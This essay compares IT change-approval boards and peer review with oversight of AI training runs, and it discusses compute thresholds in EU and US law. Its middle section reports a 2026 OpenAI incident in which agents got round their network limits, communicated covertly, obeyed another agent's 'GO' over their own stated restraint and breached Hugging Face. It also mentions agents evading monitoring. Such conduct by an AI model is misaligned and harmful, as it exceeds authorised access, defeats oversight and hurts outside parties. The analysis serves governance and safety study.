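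*Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, is often cited in arguments for abolishing change advisory boards. It draws on surveys from 2014 to 2017 and uses four measures of performance: lead time (how long finished code takes to go live), deployment frequency (how often a team releases), restore time (how long the team takes to recover from a failure) and change failure rate (the share of changes that damage the service and need a repair). Approval from outside the team was associated with worse results on the first three measures and had no correlation with the change failure rate. The book describes such approval as "worse than having no change approval process at all".

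DORA, which Forsgren led and Google now owns, tested the point again in a survey of almost 1,000 people. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) used the four measures to divide respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers. Respondents whose firms required an outside body or a senior manager to formally approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite.

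Respondents who needed formal approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, but only 12 per cent of all respondents were low performers. If, for illustration, half of respondents needed formal approval, about 17 per cent of that half would be low performers, against 7 per cent of the others. More than four in five of those who needed formal approval would not be low performers.

Part of the result also follows from how DORA measures performance. Elite teams typically get finished code into use in less than a day. A team that needs approval from a weekly board, with two days' notice, can't do that however good its code is. But a weekly board doesn't explain the lead times of the bottom group, which typically ran from one to six months. Something else must have been slowing those firms down, possibly the age of their systems or the number of teams that had to agree.

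The finding on failures is more important here, but it is the weaker of the two. Respondents estimated their own change failure rate by choosing a range, and the lowest range was 0 to 15 per cent. Every rate the FCA gave for its firms, including the 3.8 per cent for major changes, would fall within it. If a board cut its firm's failure rate from 4 per cent to 2.2 per cent, the improvement would be valuable, but the firm would still choose the same range. The question could detect only large differences, such as the one between most teams and DORA's low performers, who typically reported failure rates of 46 to 60 per cent.

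Puppet Labs had already found signs of this problem in the 2014 data, where the change failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing. Almost everyone still considers testing useful, so a survey that could not detect its benefit might well fail to detect one from boards.

It is also unclear which way the cause runs. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, and Yates says that firms sometimes set up boards after a run of failures. If so, a survey taken at a single moment would show boards and poor performance together even if boards did no harm. DORA's data did support the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases and then to more failures, and the batching example makes that plausible. But supporting DORA's flat prediction that more approvals "will make things worse" would require data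 that follow firms over time.

The way DORA recruited respondents may also have affected its findings. It found them through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on, so most probably knew about DevOps already and many probably disliked boards. The link between approval and performance was statistically significant at the 5% level, while most links in DORA's model were significant at the 0.1% level. Respondents also rated their own teams. Deutsche Bank ran the DORA survey internally, and Team Topologies reports that Toby Weston, an engineer there, warned that experienced teams might judge themselves more harshly than weaker ones.

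Newer surveys have mostly repeated the finding about speed. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports on financial firms studied by Octopus Deploy, which makes deployment software. Firms that used a committee from several departments scored roughly 40 to 60 per cent lower on delivery than firms with very complicated approval chains but no committee. Firms that required one approval had a median score three times that of firms that required six.

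Fleming also found that bringing in the team's own manager made approvals faster, apparently because other departments answered a manager sooner than the team. This result is less helpful for selling automation. None of these scores measures failures, so the survey can't show whether the committees caught any problems.

*The New Change Management*, by the market research company Forrester, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability, business results or failure rates. But the correlation between effective change management and availability was among the strongest in the research. This may be partly because people whose systems stay up are inclined to call their process effective. Forrester also points out that the research behind *Accelerate* compared centralised with decentralised approval, and did not show that firms should do without a change process.

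Arithmetic and surveys both provide good evidence that boards slow work down. The evidence on whether boards prevent or cause failures is poor, because neither DORA nor the FCA compared similar changes with and without a board. Sending every change to a committee is hard to justify when it will cause delay and may not prevent failures. A committee that meets a few times a year to consider changes that could destroy the company is much easier to justify, though nobody has shown that this works either.

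### A colleague's review in place of the board

DORA recommends that firms replace outside approval with peer review. An engineer prepares each change in a separate copy of the code, and the team's software runs automated tests on it. Another engineer then reads the change and comments. The software prevents the change from being merged into the main copy until someone other than its author approves it, and records who did. An automated pipeline then installs the change, and monitoring software checks for errors.

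Teams can add limits that reviewers can't waive. DORA gives the example of a check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. Peer review and automated checks together handle a small change in hours. DORA wants the normal process to be fast enough for emergencies too, which would remove one of the main reasons for labeling ordinary changes as emergencies.

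Under this scheme the board stops reviewing individual changes. It tells teams about one another's plans, helps them improve their process, and takes part in business decisions such as whether to launch on time with a known risk. DORA still wants teams to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely, so the scheme still sorts changes by risk.

Forsgren and colleagues say a teammate's approval satisfies segregation of duties, provided that the teammate took no part in writing the change. DORA's 2019 report also accepts pair programming, where two engineers write the code together at one screen. That seems to break Forsgren and colleagues' condition, because the second engineer is also an author. The pair will catch many slips, but they are likely to share a misunderstanding, and nobody else has reviewed the code.

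Yates argues that peer review is a better defence against fraud than a board. He is probably right about a lone programmer who hides fraudulent code, since a reviewer may read it and a board almost certainly won't. His argument is weaker when author and reviewer want the same outcome, as teammates who share a manager, a deadline and often a bonus may. If the board included someone from finance, the team would at least have to tell that person about the change.

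Peer review also misses things. The FCA found that firms relied heavily on it and on manual testing, and called both prone to human error. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA thought its sample was too small to be conclusive. It also found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had better results, but it measured incidents per change, and splitting one change into ten lowers that rate even if the number of incidents stays the same.

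AI tools are adding to the reviewers' work. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 95 per cent of respondents said they relied on AI, and 30 per cent had little or no trust in the code it produced. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's finding that people who use more AI report both higher throughput and more instability. This is again a correlation in self-reported data.

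CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) offers similar evidence. The company, which sells tools for testing and releasing code, found that AI-driven changes were breaking more often and taking longer to fix, and that checking them had become the main bottleneck. If a team's output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have half as much time for each change. They could become as overloaded as the board with 90 seconds per request, but without a meeting where the overload would be visible.

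### How Wendy's wound down its board

*DevOps and CAB* (Stanke and Elemary, 2023), a conference talk by two people who supported the change, describes how the American restaurant chain Wendy's replaced its change advisory board in stages. Hany Elemary was a consultant serving as principal architect of the company's digital ordering systems, and Dave Stanke worked for DORA and Google Cloud, which was a partner in the project.

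When Elemary's team arrived in October 2022, Wendy's released new versions of its ordering software about once every six weeks. Closer cooperation between developers and testers cut that to two weeks within three months, but the interval then stopped shrinking. The change advisory board met on Tuesdays and Thursdays and wanted paperwork 24 hours ahead. With that deadline and gaps of two and five days between meetings, a change would wait about three days on average. Elemary measured the whole process and found that a change that took a day or two to write needed at least three more days to go live.

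The people who ran the board asked about compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Elemary read up on the law and found that it didn't require a board. As he understood it, the law required accurate financial reporting, efforts to prevent fraud, a record of who had done what and a way to deal with problems, and he thought an automated pipeline could provide all of that. But Wendy's auditor had certified a process that named the specific tool the company used. It took the chief technology officer two and a half months to get the auditor to accept more flexible wording.

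Wendy's then loosened the process in four steps:

1. A smaller board of engineers and managers who knew the ordering system took over. Teams posted requests in a chat channel at any time and needed two approvals.
2. Only changes that significantly affected the system's architecture needed approval. Teams could make standard changes without telling the board.
3. Even for significant changes, silence counted as consent. A team posted its plan, waited between 30 minutes and an hour for objections, and went ahead if there were none.
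4. Teams made the change first and told the others afterwards.

Wendy's made more than 30 releases in September 2023. Elemary counted 14 serious incidents in 2021, 13 in 2022 and two in 2023 up to the time of the talk. Even allowing for the incomplete year, a fall from 13 to two is unlikely to be luck. The counts may not be comparable, though, because he introduced them as covering the two most serious grades of incident and then described the 2023 incidents as belonging to the top grade.

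The improvement can't all be attributed to abolishing the old board, because a new team had also taken over the software, reorganised how developers and testers worked, and set out to fix an architecture that made new features hard to add. The speakers also had good reason to present the change as a success. Still, the case shows that a large listed company could drop a traditional board without an obvious rise in serious failures, and that its auditor would agree to the change.

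The four steps also gave up different kinds of control. After the first, two people who understood the system still had to approve a change. After the third, a bad change could go through because everyone who might have objected was away. After the fourth, nobody outside the team could stop a change before it went live, and the company depended on its tests and on rollback. Elemary said that even an hour's outage could cost Wendy's millions of dollars, but a restaurant chain can restore the old version and resume taking orders. For a change that staff could not reverse, the fourth step would be reckless, and the third would need a much longer wait.

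## Whether a training run can be treated as a change

IT change control relies on four assumptions that policies seldom state: a change does no harm until it reaches production (the live systems that people depend on), staff can restore the old version if the new one fails, a long record of success shows which changes are routine, and a competent reviewer can tell from the request roughly what the change will do. Each assumption sometimes fails in IT, as Knight Capital and CrowdStrike found out, but they hold often enough for the classes to be useful. They fit training runs less well, and some kinds of run much less well than others.

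### Harm before any release

IT departments expect harm to begin in production, so they let engineers work in test environments largely without review by a change advisory board. An AI developer that thinks the same way will put its best safeguards around released models and weaker ones around models it is still training or testing. OpenAI did roughly this until July 2026.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started in training. In May and June the company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents that could run commands and other tools and act on the results. In many training tasks, OpenAI gave them no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. On 12 May an agent nevertheless left a message for other agents on a shared internal service,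 and on 26 May an agent reached the internet.

By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed its evaluations, including a very difficult test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Within days, agents taking the test were communicating again. While looking for solutions to the test, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the breach the next day.

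The misbehaviour therefore began during training, and an outside company suffered harm during an evaluation. The model mainly responsible never reached a release decision, so a board that approved only releases would never have reviewed it.

One of the agents wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from parties with no authority to give them.

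The assumption could still hold under a broader definition of production. OpenAI's shared research systems were a running service for its own staff, so setting agents to work on them was a change in ITIL's sense, and OpenAI could have required a request for change before each evaluation. But nobody would have listed Hugging Face among the affected systems, because the evaluation had no connection to Hugging Face until the agents created one.

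OpenAI's later tests suggest how much the weaker safeguards mattered. In a simulation of the evaluation, models attempted to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT customers. The company already monitored many of its largest reinforcement learning runs, but not these evaluations, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures come from OpenAI, which built the tests after it knew what to look for, so they may not show how well the same safeguards would work in a different incident.

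Pretraining fits the IT assumption better than reinforcement learning with tools, where the model acts on computer systems throughout the run. A model in pretraining only predicts text, so it has no tools for breaking into anything. The main danger before anyone uses it is that someone steals the weights.

### What a rollback restores

In one way, a model is easier to restore than most software. A developer that saved a checkpoint can return to exactly that model, whereas a bank that has migrated its ledger usually cannot restore the old one so easily.

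The July incident shows the limits of this. When the security team rebuilt the shared service, it incidentally cleared the agents' messages. The rebuild returned the systems to their old state but not the model, and the agents had set up a new way to communicate by 8 July. After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which stopped that model from doing anything further but did not help Hugging Face, whose credentials and data the agents had already copied. Agents running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had put some of the private data into a public dataset, and deleting every copy of both models would not have made that data private again.

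It can also be unclear which checkpoint to restore. An IT department usually knows which release introduced a fault. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the limits of the agents' environment both rose during a training run that contributed to the research model. When the rise is gradual, there may be no last good version, because each version is slightly worse than the one before.

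For a pretraining run on isolated machines, the backout plan is simply to stop the job, delete the checkpoints and accept the loss of the computing time. For a run in which agents can reach other systems, the plan also has to cover whatever they might reach, so "restore previous checkpoint" is an incomplete plan.

### Routine runs and rare ones

AI companies do many small training runs. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes its customer-service model every night on the day's corrected transcripts, using the same method and the same tests. After about ten months it will have done 300 runs. If none has failed, the formula for standard changes gives a failure rate below about 1 per cent. A template makes sense here, as it does for adding storage to a file server.

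Large pretraining runs are at the other extreme, because even a leading developer makes only a few of them. Five runs without a disaster would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the runs are alike, and developers deliberately make each new one larger or different. Safe runs with weaker models provide little evidence about a stronger one, for the same reason that four harmless CrowdStrike updates provided little evidence about the fifth.

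A small change is not necessarily routine, however. OpenAI had already run ExploitGym on other models, but the model being tested was new. Another warning sign was that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. A template for the evaluation would have needed to specify which models it covered and what should happen when a task appeared impossible.

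### How the FDA approves updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an established method for approving repeated changes to machine-learning systems in medical devices. It reviews many devices before manufacturers may sell them, and a significant change to a device can require a new submission. This is awkward for manufacturers of software that reads X-rays, who may want to retrain it every few months. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later.

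The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan's description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. Its modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and distribute the update, with pass marks set in advance. Its impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. Once the FDA has authorised the device and plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. It should not release an update that misses a pass mark.

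Suppose a program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new makes of scanner if the program still finds 95 per cent of cases and raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy patients. The plan doesn't cover retraining the program to find pneumonia, even if the engineers follow the same steps and the result is excellent, because that would give the program a new use.

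The FDA's plan improves on an ordinary standard change, which mostly covers a procedure, by also covering a range of acceptable results. An AI developer could do the same for small fine-tuning runs by fixing the starting model, the source of the data, the tools available during training and the test scores the trained model must achieve.

The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models. The X-ray program has one job, and doctors can check its answers. A language model fine-tuned to write better code may also get better at finding security flaws, which the coding test will not measure. Its plan would need maximum scores as well as minimum ones, so that an unexpectedly high score on a dangerous skill would return the run to full review. Even then, the plan would catch only the skills that somebody had thought to test. Another difference is that the FDA approves the manufacturer's plan,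 whereas most AI developers would be approving their own.

### Why one approval is not enough

A reviewer can predict the effect of an IT change, within limits, because an engineer wrote it and another engineer can read it. A training run produces weights that nobody writes, so reviewers have nothing comparable to read beforehand.

If a careful board had met at the start of May to review OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, the request would have correctly stated that many of the tasks gave agents no internet access and no means of communication. The board would probably have approved it. During training, agents made more attempts to get around those limits, and the training process then reinforced some of these attempts because they led to high scores.

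That is a change in behaviour, but a model's abilities also change during development, since that is the purpose of training. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the company's highest level of hacking ability. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had enough evidence to conclude that the model had reached that level. An approval from earlier in the summer would have been for a model that reviewers thought less dangerous.

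Approval could fall at five points:

| Point | What reviewers can know | What they still cannot know | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | Planned compute, data, tools and network access | What the model will learn | The run itself |
| Checkpoint | Test results for the model so far | What further training will add | Further training and riskier tests |
| Restart after a stop | Why the run stopped and what staff have fixed | Whether the fixes cover the next fault | A repeat under the same conditions |
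| Internal use | Test results for the trained model | How it behaves on long, real tasks | Access to the company's code and systems |
| Release | All of the above, plus the record of internal use | What outsiders will do with it | Access for outsiders |

A checkpoint approval has to cover the tests as well as the model, because the worst harm in July happened during a test. Scheduled reviews can also come too late. If reviews had taken place every four weeks from 12 May, the first would have been on 9 June, two weeks after an agent first reached the internet. The run therefore needs monitoring between reviews, and alerts have to reach someone who can stop it. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face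 breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By the third stage of Wendy's reforms, by contrast, a change could go ahead if no one objected. Pausing when in doubt is the better default when the work may be harming strangers and a pause loses only computing time.

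Each approval point can also delay the run. Four waits of 5.5 days, the average for the weekly board described earlier, would add 22 days to a 100-day run if the chips stood idle. Reviewers could test a checkpoint while the run continues, but the model will have changed by the time they decide. That is reasonable for pretraining, because the newer model still can't act on anything, but less reasonable for reinforcement learning with tools.

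The case for approving internal use separately rests partly on a different OpenAI model, which the company trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. It was better to find these failures with a small group of staff users, the equivalent of CrowdStrike's first 1 per cent, than after release or a company-wide rollout to engineers.

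Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put a 14-day delay at the same point, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). A newly trained frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) must wait that long before it may help to build its successors. The wait gives staff time to find problems, but it is an approval only if someone has to look at the results and can say no. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further and require companies to assess risks before they start training a frontier model and again before they use it internally.

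### The pauses of 2026 as change freezes

IT departments sometimes declare a change freeze, during which they make only urgent changes. A retailer might do so from mid-November until after Christmas, when an outage would cost the most. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training. Their pauses resemble the retailer's freeze, except that the freeze ends on a set date, while the companies said that the end of their pauses depended, at least in part, on improvements to safety and security.

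Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering what the agents had done. OpenAI then examined each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in development over safety.

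| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What had to come before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations; Astra work that met the new rules | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence that models behaved as intended |
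| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Attempts by AI agents to escape, as a test | Repairs to the weaknesses found, tighter limits on internet access, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer intends |

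During the August pause, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence about the large one, much as a bank might move its staff's accounts before its customers'. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that safety work moved to the more secure systems first. When the large run restarted on 28 August, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so it was evidently not sorting runs by size alone. The August and September announcements describe the new safeguards at length but give no figure that the large run had to meet before resuming.

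Despite the new safeguards, another research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. Detection was much faster this time. The Tribune reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, whereas the agents' activity in the summer had gone on for weeks. OpenAI paused again.

This time the company tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of them. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that it repaired the weaknesses before training resumed on 1 October. This is a much better restart test than a form stating that controls are in place, but OpenAI designed and graded the test itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR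 and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's delay had a different cause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he says that no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. Pretraining can do little harm while it is under way, but afterward Anthropic would have weights worth stealing and a model to align. Freezing before the run begins is also the least disruptive option, because it doesn't leave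 a model half-trained.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would recover some of the lost time. Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that something was postponed, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus makes it likely that Anthropic postponed the run, but it gives outsiders no way to judge in January whether the security work is good enough for the run to begin.

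## Sorting training runs by compute

A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already written rules based on this figure, and a company could use it to decide which runs need a senior reviewer.

The simple sum of chips, speed and seconds assumes that every chip sustains a known speed. Chips rarely reach the top speed that their maker advertises, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Working estimates therefore start from the peak speed and multiply it by utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips achieve on average:

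training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

It then spends 100 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips at the same utilisation, which adds about 6.0 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26 on the 76th day of reinforcement learning and ends at roughly 1.15 × 10^26.

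The formula matches the one in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act. For common kinds of language model, the guidelines also give a second method: multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in training, then by six. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 22.5 trillion tokens comes to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the pretraining run above. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them suggests an error or an omission. A reviewer inside a company could make the same comparison in a few minutes, and should ask for an explanation if an engineer has booked three times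 as many chips as the model and data need.

The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25. A cautious company would treat any run within 30 per cent of its own limit as exceeding it.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission generally counts all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer uses a model to write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to write all 100. It can leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, research that only taught the staff something, and training a separate model to score attempts in reinforcement learning.

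These exclusions make sense for estimating how capable a model is, but they suit a company's internal controls less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, and its compute would not have counted toward the model's total.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and attack |
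| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Revoked in 2025 | Report to the federal government |

President Biden's order was the first of these to set a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

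The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and so poses "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that could spread through the market or society. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason to lift the classification. IT departments could adopt the same rule, since a core banking migration is not a small change even with a good rollback plan. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same tier if it judges the model to be as capable or as influential.

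California's SB 53 applies from the moment a developer starts training, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how they review a model before releasing it or using it extensively in-house. These developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

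New York's legislature originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, but the amended law uses California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the original test as $100 million in total spending on frontier training. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford the paperwork but a poor guide to danger. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 190 days of training in the example would cost about $180 million. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could pay for that and would have met the original test, but neither state would now require it to publish a safety framework.

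None of these laws requires a developer to get permission for a run. An EU developer should estimate its compute before starting a large pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows this one to three weeks before the run begins. If it knows a week ahead and takes the full two weeks, the Commission will receive the notice a week after the run begins. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, as it would with a request for change.

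### Counting later training, and who answers for it

Both states count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification by the same developer. In the example, neither the pretraining nor the reinforcement learning reaches 10^26 alone, but together they do. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large change into small requests, like the forty harmless-looking steps of a bank's ledger migration. The EU gets the same result by treating everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle.

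A company that used only the cumulative total would have the opposite problem. If it fine-tuned a top-tier model every night on customer-service transcripts, every run would fall into the top tier. The company needs to track both the model's total compute and the compute added since someone last reviewed the model. The nightly run would have a very high total but very little added compute, so a pre-approved template might be fine for it.

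In the EU, a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes legally responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission confirms that figure but calls it indicative, and says the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For a model pretrained with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, one third is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm that took over that model and did the 100 days of reinforcement learning would far exceed this threshold and take on a provider's duties for its modification. If the original developer did the same work, the law would treat the result as the same model.

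A modifier often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't estimate the figure and the model is in the EU's systemic-risk tier, the limit becomes one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is less than a fifth of the limit it would face if the original developer had published the figure.

A threshold set as a fraction of the original compute adjusts for the size of the model. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, and a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, used a fixed threshold and would have treated a model as a new one after 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, that is 3 per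 cent of the original compute, while the EU's rule sets the threshold at 33 per cent.

The one-third rule is like requiring fresh approval for a database patch only if it rewrites a third of the database. Most patches that break things are much smaller. Fine-tuning a published model until it stops refusing dangerous requests takes little compute, yet it could change the model's risk more than months of ordinary training. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

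### Why compute is attractive

The best argument for sorting by compute is that an engineer who wants a lighter class has little room to dispute the number of chips she booked, whereas she could argue a likelihood score down from 4 to 3. The chips' owner can also check the number without seeing the model or its data, which matters when a developer rents from a cloud company. Because large runs are expensive, a high limit does not affect universities and small firms.

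Compute also gives reviewers some indication of how well a model will perform. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tend to make smaller errors in predicting text. Particular skills are harder to forecast. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. Either way, a reviewer who has only the FLOP total can expect a larger run to produce a better model but can't predict which skills will improve.

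### How a dangerous run can stay small

Training methods keep improving, so a fixed limit covers less over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. If that held for three years, developers would need only a sixteenth of the compute for the same ability:

10^26 ÷ 2^(36/9) = 10^26 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^24

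A model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would by then be under every threshold in the table. Lowering the limits would keep them tied to the same level of ability. Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising the EU's limit to 10^26, because they think regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that 10^25 brings in too many older ones. A company with its own limit has an easier task, because it can measure how much more efficient its methods have become and reset the limit after each major model.

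Distillation can also keep a model under a compute threshold. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training the student might take the same 20,000 chips for ten days, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the EU's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The student could therefore inherit much of the teacher's skill and still be below 10^25 FLOP. The first version of New York's law covered some distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The final version takes its list of covered models from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and California's law has no separate rule for distillation.

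Some small runs are dangerous from the start. Suppose a team trains the pretrained model for a week, on 256 chips, to find security flaws in software. At 35 per cent utilisation, the run uses about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in pretraining. As Erben and colleagues acknowledge, training after pretraining can greatly improve a particular skill with very little compute, so a compute limit would let through what might be the most important run of the year for anyone worried about hacking.

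Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at each question. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a skill needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference this way. He gives these figures as an illustration, without measurements, but he is right that compute used after training can replace some training compute. He goes too far when he says that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. It does not fully determine capability, but a developer that trained with a thousandth of its rivals' compute would still be at a severe disadvantage.

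These cases show how sorting by compute differs from ITIL's scheme. Under ITIL, an unfamiliar change is a normal change by default, and somebody has to assess it. Under a scheme based only on compute, an unfamiliar run gets the lightest treatment as long as it is small. The law journal article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Inside a company, a run over the threshold should always get a senior review, and a run under it should skip that review only if it also passes another test, such as one based on what the model can do.

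### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind AI models, concluded in September that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch thought OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more of its effort into the training that follows pretraining, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains.

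If a company sent a training run to its top committee only when the run used more compute than any before it, the committee would have reviewed GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 needed the review more. Ranking models by compute is therefore unreliable when the totals are fairly close and the methods differ.

Compute works better as a coarse filter. Both models were very probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so the same legal requirements would have applied to both. Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold set at one tenth of the compute of the largest known run, which would have caught GPT-5 unless it used less than that. A threshold low enough to catch GPT-5 would mean more reviews, because it would also catch runs that are merely large.

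### A limit in the job scheduler

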